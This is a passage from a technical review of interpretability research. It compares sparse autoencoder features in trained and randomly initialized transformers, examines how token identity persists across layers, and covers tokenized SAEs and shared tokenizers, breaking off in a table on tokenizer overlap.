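*Invariance of Weight Distributions in Rectified MLPs* (2017) plots this curve next to samples from a network with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 hidden neurons, and also considers non-Gaussian weights. If an input has many entries of similar size, w·x is a sum of many small random terms, so it is close to Gaussian for most weight distributions.

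The result extends to networks with several layers. As *Deep Learning without Shortcuts* (2022) explains, when the layers of a random network become very wide, the similarities converge to a fixed function that can be computed layer by layer. For ReLU layers without constant terms, this means applying κ₁ repeatedly:

| Cosine between two inputs | After 1 layer | After 2 layers | After 3 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
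| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| 0 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| −0.5 | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.53 |

Each layer moves all the similarities between inputs towards 1 but keeps their order. These similarities are the same in every wide random network of this design, so two untrained networks can score as very similar on a measure such as CKA, which compares networks by their inner products.

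The agreement also means that SAEs can find matching features in two untrained networks. If two sets of activation vectors have identical inner products, one set is a rotation of the other. Rotating the activations changes neither the reconstruction error nor the sparsity that an SAE can reach. The best dictionary for one network, once rotated, is therefore also the best for the other, and its features fire on the same inputs. In real networks the inner products match only approximately, and two SAE training runs may produce different dictionaries.

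### Tokens in a random language model

An embedding table is a linear layer whose input is a list of zeros with a single 1 at the current token's index in the vocabulary. The inner product of two such lists is 1 if the tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. By the derivation above, a wide random embedding table nearly preserves these inner products. The vectors for "file" and "nature", for example, are almost perpendicular in every random model with the same tokenizer.

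The embedding also stays in the residual stream of a random model, because the layers haven't been trained to cancel it. The token is easier to identify from the activations when the embedding is large compared with the vectors the layers add. If the token remains identifiable, the activations at any depth will form one cluster per token, and an SAE can learn single-token features there, as it can at the embedding layer.

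### The shuffled-weights test

Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their one-layer transformer to test whether its features reflected the model or only the data. They rearranged the entries within each weight matrix, which preserves the distribution of the weights but destroys their structure. Each token still had one fixed vector, which is consistent with the shuffled model having many features that respond to a single token.

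The features that were hard to interpret fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as code or LaTeX, a notation for typesetting mathematics. Bricken and colleagues concluded that training creates richer structure in the activations than the distribution of tokens alone would produce.

Their median automated score, however, was higher for the shuffled model than for the trained one. For this score, the language model Claude reads examples of text on which a feature fires and writes a short explanation. In a separate conversation, it uses only the explanation to predict the feature's activations on new text. The score is the rank correlation between predicted and true activations.

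Single-token features explain most of this. Bricken and colleagues called a feature single-token if the same token had the largest activation in all 20 of its strongest examples. The shuffled model had more of these features, and they were purer, often firing on the same token even at their weakest activations. A rule like "fires on the word *span*" is easy to write down and apply. Among all other features, the trained model's scored higher, while the shuffled model's scored about as badly as individual neurons.

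Features from the trained model did better than those from the shuffled model, both in human judgement and in their effects on the model's output. When Claude used a feature's explanation to judge which next tokens the feature makes more likely, its median accuracy was 74% for the trained model and 50%, the level of guessing, for the shuffled one. SAE training does not use these effects, so they are better evidence about the model than sensible activations are.

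### Trained and random models at larger scale

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, extended the comparison to models with many layers. They first posted the paper in January 2025 as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and have since revised it. Its subject is Pythia, a family of openly available language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size, they compared five versions:

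| Version | Weights | Token embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | as trained | as trained |
| Re-randomized, embeddings included | Gaussian noise with the mean and variance of each trained matrix | Gaussian noise of the same kind |
| Re-randomized, embeddings excluded | Gaussian noise of the same kind | as trained |
| Step 0 | the model's actual weights before training | also from before training |
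| Control | as trained | fresh Gaussian noise at every occurrence of a token |

The control removes the link between a token and its vector. If "file" occurs twice, the model receives two unrelated vectors, so the activations no longer contain consistent information about the text.

Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream, using 100 million tokens of text. They used every layer in the smallest models, every second layer in the 1-billion-parameter model and every fourth layer in the largest. Each dictionary had 64 times as many features as the layer had dimensions, and 32 features could be active at once. The language model Llama 3.1 70B wrote explanations for 100 randomly chosen features per SAE. It then read passages with certain tokens marked and judged whether the marks showed where the feature was active. The score is the probability that it ranks a correctly marked passage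 above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

In Pythia-6.9B, the curves for the trained model and the randomized versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The randomized versions were also closer to the trained model than to the control in reconstruction quality. In smaller models such as Pythia-70M, the randomized versions scored relatively low, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. The dictionaries grew with the models, and Heap and colleagues suspect that larger dictionaries contain more specific features, which are easier to classify. A larger dictionary also has room for more single-token features, so the narrowing gap may partly reflect SAE size.

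The similarity between trained and random models did not depend much on the settings. It persisted in SAEs trained on a billion tokens and, in Pythia-160M, with dictionaries from 16 to 128 times the width of the layer. For Pythia-1B, Heap and colleagues trained very small SAEs, with a dictionary only twice the width of the layer and four active features. These reconstructed the activations clearly worse but had similar interpretability scores, which casts doubt on the score itself.

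The two re-randomized versions were more like the trained model than the Step 0 version was. Training changes the overall size of the weights, and re-randomizing keeps the trained size. Heap and colleagues speculate that this matters because the size of the weights controls how activations grow along the residual stream. A randomized-weights baseline should therefore match the overall size of the trained weights, or it may exaggerate what training has added.

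### Token entropy

The scores were similar, but the features were not. Heap and colleagues measured the difference with token entropy. They took the text passages on which a feature fires most strongly and added up its activation on each vocabulary item. If p_t is the share of the total that falls on token t, the entropy is

$$H=-\sum_t p_t\log p_t$$

A feature that fires on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one whose activation is spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of log₂ 8, or 3 bits.

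In trained models, the entropy rose with depth, so features in later layers depended less on a single token. The randomized versions mostly had lower entropy, and their features did not become more complex in later layers. This fits the idea that the residual stream of a random transformer preserves token identity through every layer. The control had high entropy at every layer, as expected when the same token arrives as a different vector each time.

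The examples in the paper show why the values are low. In the model with every weight re-randomized, a feature in layer 20 fired on "Stark" in the town name Starkville, in the company name Stark Raving Solutions and in Tony Stark. The automatic explanation described the feature as nouns for people or entities with authority over something. Other features from randomized models fired on "trainers", "papers" or "tasks". In layer 8 of the trained model, by contrast, one feature fired on both "Development" and "Authority" in phrases about economic development.

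High entropy alone does not indicate an abstract feature, since the control's meaningless features also had it, but it is more informative when combined with the interpretability score. In the randomized versions of Pythia-6.9B, features that fired on many different tokens tended to have poor explanations. Only the trained model also had features with both high entropy and a high score, which fired on a variety of tokens for a reason that the explanation captured.

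Token entropy can also understate or overstate how much a feature depends on context. A feature that fires on "the" only in mathematical prose has an entropy of 0, even though it depends on context. A feature that fires on "Security" and "security" has a higher entropy if these are separate vocabulary items, but it needs no context. A feature for a common phrase can also fire on several tokens with little computation. The rise in entropy with depth is good evidence that training moves features away from single tokens, but it doesn't measure how much deeper computation those features involve.

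### Two explanations from a toy model

Heap and colleagues consider two explanations for why an SAE can describe the activations of a random network so well, both based on superposition. Data are in superposition when each data point is a sum of a few active directions, drawn from a set with more directions than the data has dimensions.

One explanation is that the input is already in superposition and random layers preserve it. Suppose an input is x = Az + ε, where z is a long list of feature values that are mostly close to zero, the columns of A are the features' directions, and ε is a little noise. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives

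$$W\mathbf{x}=(WA)\mathbf{z}+W\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$$

The result has the same form and the same feature values z, but the directions are now WA. Two random linear layers therefore produce activations with the same features in different directions. The equation doesn't cover the ReLU, but Heap and colleagues give a small example in which three features in two dimensions still look superposed after passing through a random two-layer network.

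The other explanation is that random networks amplify superposition or even create it. To test this, Heap and colleagues generated artificial data from 512 known directions in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time. They passed the data through a random two-layer network and trained SAEs on both the inputs and the outputs, then did the same for Gaussian noise with the same mean and spread. As expected, SAEs needed much less activity to reconstruct the superposed inputs than the noise inputs, but this difference almost disappeared on the outputs. A random network seems to produce fairly sparse outputs whether or not its input was in superposition. Passing word vectors through a random network also made them easier for an SAE to describe sparsely.

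Heap and colleagues found some support for both explanations and left open which one dominates in a transformer. This matters for universality because input features that random layers preserve should match across networks, while sparse structure created by a particular set of random weights has no obvious reason to. The control suggests that the interpretable features come from preservation, because a language model could not explain the features that resulted from noise at the input. But the control used trained weights, so it doesn't directly test what random weights do to noise. Neither Bricken and colleagues nor Heap and colleagues reported matching features between two random models, so the expectation that single-token features would match rests on the argument from inner products.

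### How far the results conflict

According to Heap and colleagues, Bricken and colleagues found that automated scores effectively separated random from trained one-layer models. Heap and colleagues treat this as consistent with the gap in their own smallest models. However, the appendix to *Towards Monosemanticity* reports that the shuffled model had the higher median for scores based on activations. Bricken and colleagues based their conclusion about richer structure on reading the features themselves.

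The papers agree that high automated scores can come from a random model, that single-token features are a large part of the reason, and that trained models also have another kind of feature. They disagree about small models, since the random versions scored lower in Pythia-70M and higher in the even smaller one-layer model. The experiments differ in too many ways to tell why. Bricken and colleagues analysed MLP activations and scored predicted activation strengths, while Heap and colleagues analysed the residual stream and scored a yes-or-no classification.

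Heap and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment by Karvonen and colleagues, in which SAEs extracted meaningful structure considerably better from a transformer trained on chess games than from one with random weights. Heap and colleagues suggest that language, unlike chess, has a sparse structure that corresponds to meaning. A word such as "serendipitous" is rare and has its own meaning, while a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare.

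The kind of concept being tested for may matter just as much. A knight fork depends on where several pieces stand, so no single move in the record of a game identifies it. A random network can preserve information about the moves but has not learned to work out the position from them. A random model should therefore fail a test for concepts that require computation, but single-token features are enough to pass a test that counts any consistent pattern. On this reading, the chess result is compatible with both language-model results.

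### Random parts in the sparse autoencoder

A randomized model shows which features can arise without training the model. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, instead kept the language model trained and randomized parts of the sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each feature fires, and a decoder, which holds the features' directions. The researchers fixed one of these at random values and trained the rest. In a milder version, the soft-frozen decoder, each direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

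The main experiments use layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, a language model from Google, with dictionaries of 73,728 features. The table gives results for one common type of SAE with about 160 active features per token, averaged over three runs. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces. Probing accuracy measures how well the single best feature predicts a concept such as sentiment; random guessing scores 0.5. The editing score measures whether changing feature values can alter one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without altering others.

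| SAE | Explained variance | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The main automated interpretability score was 0.87, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. Even with a frozen encoder, where each feature fires according to a random projection of the activations, about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

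Korznikov and colleagues somewhat overstate their results when they say that their baselines match fully trained SAEs. Their headline figures use the best baseline for each measure, and no single baseline comes close to the trained SAEs on all of them. Across models and layers, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. The results do support the narrower conclusion that good scores on these tests are not enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features.

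The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still gain a component of length 0.6 in any perpendicular direction during training. This is a large change, because a random vector in this 2,304-dimensional space typically has a cosine of only about 0.02 with a given feature. Raising the minimum cosine to 0.95 reduces the free component to about 0.31. Explained variance then fell to 0.69, but probing accuracy was still 0.64 and the editing score 0.68. Much of the performance on these two tests therefore remains even with little freedom to learn directions.

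None of these baselines can separate the effect of the model from the effect of its input, because the activations still come from a trained model. An interpretable feature in a frozen SAE could reflect the current token or something the model computed. Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, some far more common than others. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the directions and the best recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered directions were among the most common, which hints that SAEs pick up common patterns most easily. If SAEs behave similarly on text, features for common tokens should be among the first they find in any model, trained or random.

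## Token identity and embeddings in language models

A randomly initialized transformer preserves the current token's identity because its layers have not been trained to remove it. Training gives related tokens similar embeddings, which can make two models more alike in their early layers. It also lets later layers overwrite the token, which can make the models less alike in those layers.

### One token and no layers

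A language model looks up the embedding vector of a token, such as "Barack", in a table and adds it to the residual stream. At the output, the model takes the inner product of the vector in the stream with each vocabulary item's vector in a second table, called the unembedding. These inner products are called logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

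In the transformer with no layers that Elhage and colleagues consider, nothing happens between the two tables. If e_z is the embedding of the current token z and u_y the unembedding vector of a possible next token y, the predicted probability is

$$q(y\mid z)=\frac{\exp(\mathbf{u}_y\cdot\mathbf{e}_z)}{\sum_{y'}\exp(\mathbf{u}_{y'}\cdot\mathbf{e}_z)}$$

The words before z don't appear in this formula, so the model has to make the same prediction after every "Barack". Training minimises the average negative log-probability of the token that actually comes next. Over all occurrences of z, that average is

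$$-\sum_y p(y\mid z)\log q(y\mid z)=H\big(p(\cdot\mid z)\big)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid z)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid z)\big)$$

where p(y|z) is the frequency with which y follows z in the text. The entropy H doesn't depend on the model. The divergence D_KL is zero if q equals p and positive otherwise. The best possible model therefore reproduces the bigram frequencies, and its logits are log p(y|z) plus a constant for each z, which the softmax cancels.

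In practice, a language model has to compress bigram frequencies. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the full table has 2.5 billion entries, while two tables of 768-dimensional vectors, the width of GPT-2 Small, contain only about 77 million numbers. Tokens with similar successors end up with similar vectors partly because there isn't room to treat each token separately.

### Co-occurrence and the shape of the embedding table

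The bigram log-probability has two parts:

$$\log p(y\mid z)=\log\frac{p(y,z)}{p(y)\,p(z)}+\log p(y)$$

The first part is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the pair, which compares how often the pair occurs with how often it would occur if its tokens were independent. The second part is the same for every z. So in a model with no layers, two tokens have different embeddings because they have different PMI with the tokens that may follow. "Monday" and "Tuesday" precede mostly the same words, so their embeddings should be close together.

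Elhage and colleagues point out the parallel with a 2014 result by Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg, who showed that many early word embeddings amount to factorisations of a table of this kind. Levy and Goldberg's best-known case is word2vec, a method that learns word vectors by distinguishing real pairs of nearby words from random pairs. For a word w and a neighbour c, let x be the inner product of their vectors. The part of the word2vec objective that involves this pair is

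$$\#(w,c)\,\log\sigma(x)+k\,\frac{\#(w)\,\#(c)}{N}\,\log\sigma(-x)$$

where # counts occurrences, N is the total number of pairs, k is the number of random pairs per real pair, and σ is the logistic function. Setting the derivative with respect to x to zero gives

$$x=\log\frac{\#(w,c)\,N}{\#(w)\,\#(c)}-\log k=\mathrm{PMI}(w,c)-\log k$$

Suppose a text has a million pairs, and w occurs in 1,000 of them and c in 2,000. By chance, they would occur together about twice. If they occur together 200 times, their PMI is log 100, or about 4.6, and with k = 5 the target for the inner product is log 100 − log 5, or about 3.0. A second training run on the same text has the same target, whatever its random initialization.

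The two runs' embeddings can still differ. If an unembedding table U and an embedding table E multiply to the target table M, then so do UA⁻¹ and AE, for any invertible matrix A. A can stretch the embedding space, so two perfect solutions can have different distances between tokens. A similarity score based on inner products could then be low, even though a linear map would convert one embedding table into the other.

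Something else has to select among the solutions, and a preference for small weights would be enough. Many training procedures include one, called weight decay. Let M = PSQᵀ be the singular value decomposition of the target, which splits it into two sets of perpendicular directions and a diagonal table S of strengths. The solution with the smallest sum of squared weights has E = RS^{1/2}Qᵀ for some rotation R, and

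$$E^{\top}E=Q\,S\,Q^{\top}$$

The rotation cancels out in the inner products between embeddings. Under this assumption, the co-occurrence table determines every inner product, so two runs produce the same similarities between tokens.

Random embeddings also share some structure across models, but only in that all different tokens are about equally dissimilar. Trained models share more. Dooms and Wilhelm report that in GPT-2, the vectors of closely related tokens such as "cat" and "Cat" usually have a cosine similarity between 0.5 and 0.8. A baseline with randomized weights doesn't capture this part of the similarity between models, because a random model hasn't learned which tokens occur together. This part is still trivial convergence, since a table of co-occurrence counts is enough to produce it.

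The argument is weaker for models with layers. According to Elhage and colleagues, the layers also predict some of the bigram statistics, often those that follow general rules of grammar, which leaves the direct path from embedding to unembedding to predict exceptions such as "Obama" after "Barack". The embeddings must also supply information the layers need. Co-occurrence is a good reason to expect similar embedding tables in two large models trained on similar text, but there may be other reasons.

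### How long the token stays readable

According to *Bigram Subnetworks*, the first layer of a full model sharply changes activations, aligning them with the next token instead of the current one. The vector for "Barack" therefore changes direction early. The parameters responsible for bigram prediction are concentrated in the first layer's MLP.

The first layer can change the direction of a token's vector without making the token harder to identify. If it replaces the vector for "Barack" with another that is also nearly the same for every "Barack", an observer could still tell which token is present. Activation correlation depends on when features fire, not on their directions, so it would be just as inflated.

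In *Tokenized SAEs*, first presented at a 2024 workshop, Thomas Dooms and Daniel Wilhelm tested how strongly a model's activations reflect the current token alone. They ran 38,000 prompts through several models and recorded the activation at the last position in each layer. They compared it with the activations that the same layer produces when the model reads only a start marker and a single token, for every token in the vocabulary. If context mattered little, the closest match would be the prompt's own last token. At every layer, this was the case for more than 20% of prompts, even in Google's Gemma 2B, which has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. A random guess would almost never be right, even though tokens that differ only in capitals or spaces counted as the same.

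The cosine similarities in this test were also high, but they are less informative. All activations in a layer may share a large component, which raises every cosine regardless of the token. A ranking is less sensitive to this shared component.

Dooms and Wilhelm add that a vector based on the last few tokens approximates the activation but predicts text much less well. The current token can make up a large part of an activation vector and still matter less for what the model does next. This is a problem for similarity scores, which generally give more weight to the large parts of a vector than to the useful ones.

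In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) trained probes, which are simple classifiers, on the activations of 25 language models to identify each word's lexeme, or dictionary form ("walk" for "walked"). Linear probes on English text were right for 80–100% of words in early layers and got worse with depth. Accuracy fell most in models such as BERT, which use context from both sides of a word, and least in models with more than 5 billion parameters that predict the next token. Average accuracy fell from 95% to 25% in Turkish, but was still 60–80% in later layers in Russian and Chinese.

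A lexeme is not a token, since "walk" and "walked" are different tokens and a rare word may consist of several. But the lexeme probes seem to have relied on recognising word forms. As a control, Li and Subramani gave each word form a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Random labels have no pattern, so this probe had to recognise each word form separately, and it did about as well as the lexeme probe at every depth. The lexeme probes' accuracy is therefore a fair guide to how readable the word itself remains.

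Some of the decline may have causes other than lost information. A lexeme probe has many options to choose from, and rare words caused most of the errors. Probes for inflection, such as tense or number, choose among far fewer options and stayed at 90–100% in English throughout. Li and Subramani acknowledge that task difficulty could explain part of this contrast.

In middle layers, probes on the outputs of attention heads identified lexemes with only about 20–40% accuracy, compared with 60–90% for probes on the residual stream. This fits the idea that information about the word survives mainly as a term in the residual stream's running sum. In two models with saved training checkpoints, lexeme accuracy was highest early in training and tended to fall afterwards, so models seem to learn to move away from the token, but slowly and incompletely.

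### Counting single-token features

In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Seonglae Cho and colleagues looked for token identity in 3.9 million features from published SAEs for six models, including GPT-2 Small. They applied three criteria to the 20 tokens that most activated each feature.

The gap, (v₁ − v₂)/v₁, measures how far the top token's activation, v₁, stands above the second largest, v₂. Purity is the share of the 20 places that belong to one word, counting variants such as "Manhattan" and "MANHATTAN" together. The last criterion requires the top token to begin a word, as marked by a preceding space, which excludes fragments from the middle of words.

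The number of features that qualify in GPT-2 Small depends heavily on the thresholds:

| Minimum gap | Minimum purity | Word-initial only | Features | Relative to one layer | Relative to all 12 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | no | 7,171 | 29.2% | 2.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | no | 4,227 | 17.2% | 1.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | yes | 364 | 1.48% | 0.12% |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | yes | 148 | 0.60% | 0.05% |

Cho and colleagues report a range from 0.6% to 29.2%, calculated by dividing a count from all 12 layers by the 24,576 features of a single layer. Dividing by the total of 294,912 features instead, as in the last column, gives only 2.4% even at the loosest thresholds.

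Cho and colleagues use the thresholds in the third row for their main results. At these values, the word criterion removes 91% of the features that pass the other two. The word criterion makes sense for a study of words, but a feature for a word fragment is as much a product of the tokenizer as a feature for "Manhattan". The gap criterion is also odd for this purpose, because a feature that fires equally strongly on "Manhattan" and "MANHATTAN" has a gap of zero and fails.

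Of the 364 features, 331 (91%) are in layer 0. The GPT-2 Small SAE for this layer is applied to the residual stream before the first block, according to its entry (*0-RES-JB*) on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE features. At that point the stream contains only the token's embedding and a vector for its position, so all 24,576 of the SAE's features, not just the 331, can depend only on the token and its position. Finding single-token features there confirms that SAEs pick up the embedding table. The direction of a single-token feature in GPT-2 has an average cosine of 0.67 with the embedding of its top token, compared with 0.39 for other features.

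The count falls to 17 in layer 1 and to 1 in layer 8. But when Dooms and Wilhelm examined the first 21 features of the same layer-8 SAE by hand, they classified nine as responding to a single token, such as "told", "example" or "recipe". Four more responded to small groups of tokens, such as "weeks", "months" and "years". The difference between nine in 21 and one in 24,576 is too large to be sampling error. Dooms and Wilhelm estimate that 35–45% of the features in SAEs of this kind mainly reconstruct common single tokens. The stricter count probably falls so steeply more because of its criteria than because of the model.

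The counts for the Gemma models are inconclusive. Cho and colleagues used a different detector for these models, which compares each feature's direction with every token embedding and applies the gap criterion to the cosines. It selects features above the 99th percentile of their own layer, so it can't find more than about 1% of the features in any layer. In most layers of Gemma 2 2B, it selects between 0.3% and 1%. Of eight types of SAE trained on the same layer, six gave similar shares of 0.92–0.99%, but these were all close to the limit. The other two gave about 0.4%.

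The change between layers 0 and 1 is better established. Cho and colleagues searched layer 1 for a match to each layer-0 feature, meaning a feature whose direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.3, and found none for 86.8% of them. Between layers 1 and 2, only 16.0% had no match. They also compared the 50 main directions of each layer's dictionary, on a scale where 1 means the same subspace. GPT-2 scored 0.26 between layers 0 and 1 and above 0.9 between later layers. Two random 50-dimensional subspaces of GPT-2's 768-dimensional stream would score about 0.22, so the first block changes the main directions almost completely. This agrees with the sharp change reported in *Bigram Subnetworks*. In Gemma 2 2B, the score was 0.23 between layers 0 and 1 and rose to only about 0.5 in later layers, so its dictionaries keep changing.

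Cho and colleagues report that single-token features persist through the first block better than other features. On average, the similarity of a single-token feature to its best match in layer 1 was 10.7 standard deviations above that of random pairs, compared with 4.0 for other features.

### Removing a token's feature

To test whether the model uses these features, Cho and colleagues removed them one at a time. At each position where feature i was active, they subtracted its contribution f_i(x)d_i from the residual stream, ran the remaining layers, and measured how much the logit of the feature's own token changed. For comparison, they removed other features of similar strength. In 178 of 208 layers, across five models, removing single-token features lowered the logit significantly more. They tested only one layer of GPT-2 and found the same result.

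The effects are mostly tiny. The median change was −0.0024 for the GemmaScope SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, which lowers the token's odds by about 0.2%. The measurement is also narrow. A feature for "Manhattan" is active where the model has just read "Manhattan", and the logits at that position predict the next token, so Cho and colleagues measured the effect on the model's prediction that "Manhattan" will immediately repeat. A change in this prediction shows that the direction has some effect on the output, but the current token's identity is useful mainly for predicting other words.

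Part of the effect comes from how closely a feature's direction aligns with the token's embedding. In layer 1 of Llama 3.1 8B, removing a single-token feature lowered the logit by 1.91 on average. Removing the other features whose directions were closest to the embedding lowered it by 1.32, although most of these were much less closely aligned than the single-token features.

Removing features from deeper layers did more damage to the final logit. Damage to the layers in between was 4 to 16 times larger for early removals than for late ones, which Cho and colleagues interpret as early features supporting the layers that follow. But this damage is summed over later layers, and in a 26-layer model an early layer has more than 20 layers after it while a late one has only a few, so much of the difference could come from the number of layers.

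The results also depended on who trained the SAE and how. Cho and colleagues removed each feature and applied the unembedding directly at the same layer. In the table, "token recovers" is the share of features for which the token's rank then stayed within twice its previous rank.

| Model | SAE family | Layers where removal affected a later layer | Token recovers | Median logit change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
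| Gemma 2 2B | GemmaScope | 25 of 26 | 70.6% | −0.0024 |
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 25 of 25 | 68.0% | −0.0050 |
| Gemma 2 9B | GemmaScope | 41 of 42 | 62.1% | −0.0055 |
| Gemma 3 1B | GemmaScope | 24 of 26 | 90.8% | −0.0030 |
| Gemma 3 1B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | 68.4% | −0.0270 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | LlamaScope | 10 of 32 | 97.7% | −0.3744 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | LlamaScope | 11 of 32 | 95.5% | −0.0031 |

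Cho and colleagues conclude that LlamaScope features are redundant, because something else supplies the token when one of them is removed. They describe this as a difference between SAE families on the same base model, but their full-depth LlamaScope results come only from Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-R1 8B, where they tested no other family. The contrast with Gemma could therefore come from the models rather than the SAEs. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the supposedly redundant features also caused by far the largest drop in the final logit, so "redundant" applies only at the layer where they were removed.

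The comparisons within a single model are more reliable, and they show an effect of the SAE. Across 627 cases where GemmaScope and BatchTopK both had a feature for the same token in the same layer, removing the BatchTopK feature disturbed later layers more. In layer 22 of Gemma 2 2B, removing the feature for "al" changed its logit by −0.38 with one SAE and by −2.72 with the other. The paired features affected nearly the same number of later layers in 93% of pairs for tokens from code and mathematics, but in only 29% of pairs for function words.

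In these cases the language model and the token are the same, so only the SAE can account for the difference. Anyone comparing features across two models should therefore use SAEs trained in the same way. Conversely, two features for "al" may fire in almost the same places and have a high activation correlation, yet account for very different amounts of what the model does with the token.

### A lookup vector for every token

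If an SAE spends much of its dictionary on tokens, one remedy is to give it the tokens for free. Dooms and Wilhelm add a lookup table to the SAE, with one vector ℓ_z for each vocabulary item z:

$$\mathbf{x}\approx\mathbf{b}+\sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i+\boldsymbol{\ell}_z$$

The result is called a tokenized SAE. Each token's vector ℓ_z starts as a scaled-down copy of the activation that the model produces for that token alone, and is then trained along with the SAE's other parameters. The dictionary only needs to represent the part of the activation that the token doesn't explain.

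In layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, tokenized SAEs reconstructed activations as well as ordinary ones with about 25% fewer active features. Across GPT-2's layers 5 to 11, they reached the ordinary SAEs' final quality 6 to 10 times faster. For Pythia-1.4B, Dooms and Wilhelm measured how much worse the language model predicts text when it has to work with the SAE's reconstruction, as a fraction of its normal loss:

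| Layer of Pythia-1.4B | Ordinary SAE | Tokenized SAE | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.076 | 0.045 | 41% |
| 16 | 0.081 | 0.055 | 32% |
| 20 | 0.155 | 0.121 | 22% |

The lookup table helps at every depth but less in later layers, which is consistent with the lexeme probes becoming less accurate there. The SAEs were trained on only 70 million tokens, so the benefit might shrink with longer training, though Dooms and Wilhelm saw no sign of the ordinary SAEs catching up.

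How much of the reconstruction does the lookup account for? Dooms and Wilhelm don't report the error of the lookup table on its own, which would answer the question directly. The closest figure is a balance that they track during training:

$$\hat\alpha=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{z}\frac{\boldsymbol{\ell}^{0}_z\cdot\boldsymbol{\ell}_z}{\|\boldsymbol{\ell}^{0}_z\|^2}$$

Here ℓ⁰_z is the activation for token z alone, n is the number of tokens, and the balance is 1 if the table keeps these activations unchanged. In GPT-2, the balance settled at about 0.6 in layer 5 and 0.5 in layer 11. In Pythia-1.4B, it settled at 0.43 in layer 16.

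The balances support the claim that token-specific vectors remain useful deep in these models, but they aren't percentages of the activation explained by the lookup. At a balance of 0.5, for example, if the activation has the same length as the token-only vector and consists of half that vector plus something perpendicular to it, the token part makes up a quarter of the squared length. The balance also depends on where training starts. Dooms and Wilhelm found that one starting value could lead to about 0.3 and another to about 0.5, with a better loss in the second case.

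The remaining features look less tied to single tokens. Fewer than 5% of the tokenized SAEs' features fired on any token presented alone. In a blind rating of 20 features per SAE, on a scale from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep meaning), the average rose from 1.7 to 3.0 for one type of SAE and from 1.1 to 2.9 for another. The sample is small, and Dooms and Wilhelm advise caution. The tokenized SAEs also had more dead features, which never fire noticeably. In GPT-2's layers 5 to 10, between 10% and 50% of their features were dead.

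Tokenized SAEs could reduce the number of trivial matches between two models, because neither dictionary would need a feature for the token "told". But the lookup vector is added only to the reconstruction. The feature activations f_i(x) still depend on the whole activation vector, including its information about the token, so a shared token can still inflate their correlations.

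## Comparing models with shared, inherited or different tokenizers

Two models can share a token only if both of their tokenizers produce it. Comparing models with different tokenizers should therefore remove some of the similarity that comes from reading the same inputs. How much it removes depends on how much the tokenizers actually differ and on what else the models' inputs have in common.

### How a tokenizer creates features

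Many language models use byte-pair encoding (BPE) to split text into tokens. BPE starts with a vocabulary of single bytes, the units in which computers store text. It then counts all pairs of neighbouring tokens in a large sample of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. For example, "t" and "h" might merge early, and "th" and "e" later. The tokenizer splits new text by applying the same merges in the same order.

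A tokenizer cuts rarer words into pieces that need not mean anything. In one of their small dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues found a feature that fires on " P" at the start of words that the tokenizer cuts after the first letter, such as " P" + "attern". These words have little in common except their first letter and the place where they are cut.

Features can also reflect the tokenizer's rules. Base64 is a notation that writes arbitrary data as a string of letters, digits and two symbols. One of the base64 features in Bricken and colleagues' model fires mainly on digits. It promotes the same next tokens as the feature for letters, but promotes digits much less. Ten of the 64 base64 characters are digits, so in a random string a digit should follow a digit about 16% of the time. But the tokenizer merges neighbouring digits, so "89" is one token. The model can therefore predict that the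 token after a single digit won't be a digit.

Hebrew letters, like Arabic ones, take two bytes, and most characters in the script share the same first byte. The model similarly has a feature that fires on this byte and predicts the bytes that can complete a character.

Both features help the model predict text and could help any model with the same tokenizer. Finding them in a second model is evidence about the tokenizer more than about base64 or Hebrew. They would not help a model whose tokenizer separates every digit or keeps every Hebrew letter whole.

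### Inherited tokenizers

Models from different developers may share a tokenizer, because developers reuse each other's. In *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) checked how often other tokenizers split a string at exactly the same places as GPT-4's. They tested 1,813 pairs of American and British forms, such as "traveler" and "traveller", plus short validation passages and text written by language models.

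| Tokenizer | American forms | British forms | Validation passages | Generated text | All strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StableLM-2 | 100% | 100% | 80.8% | 81.2% | 91.9% |
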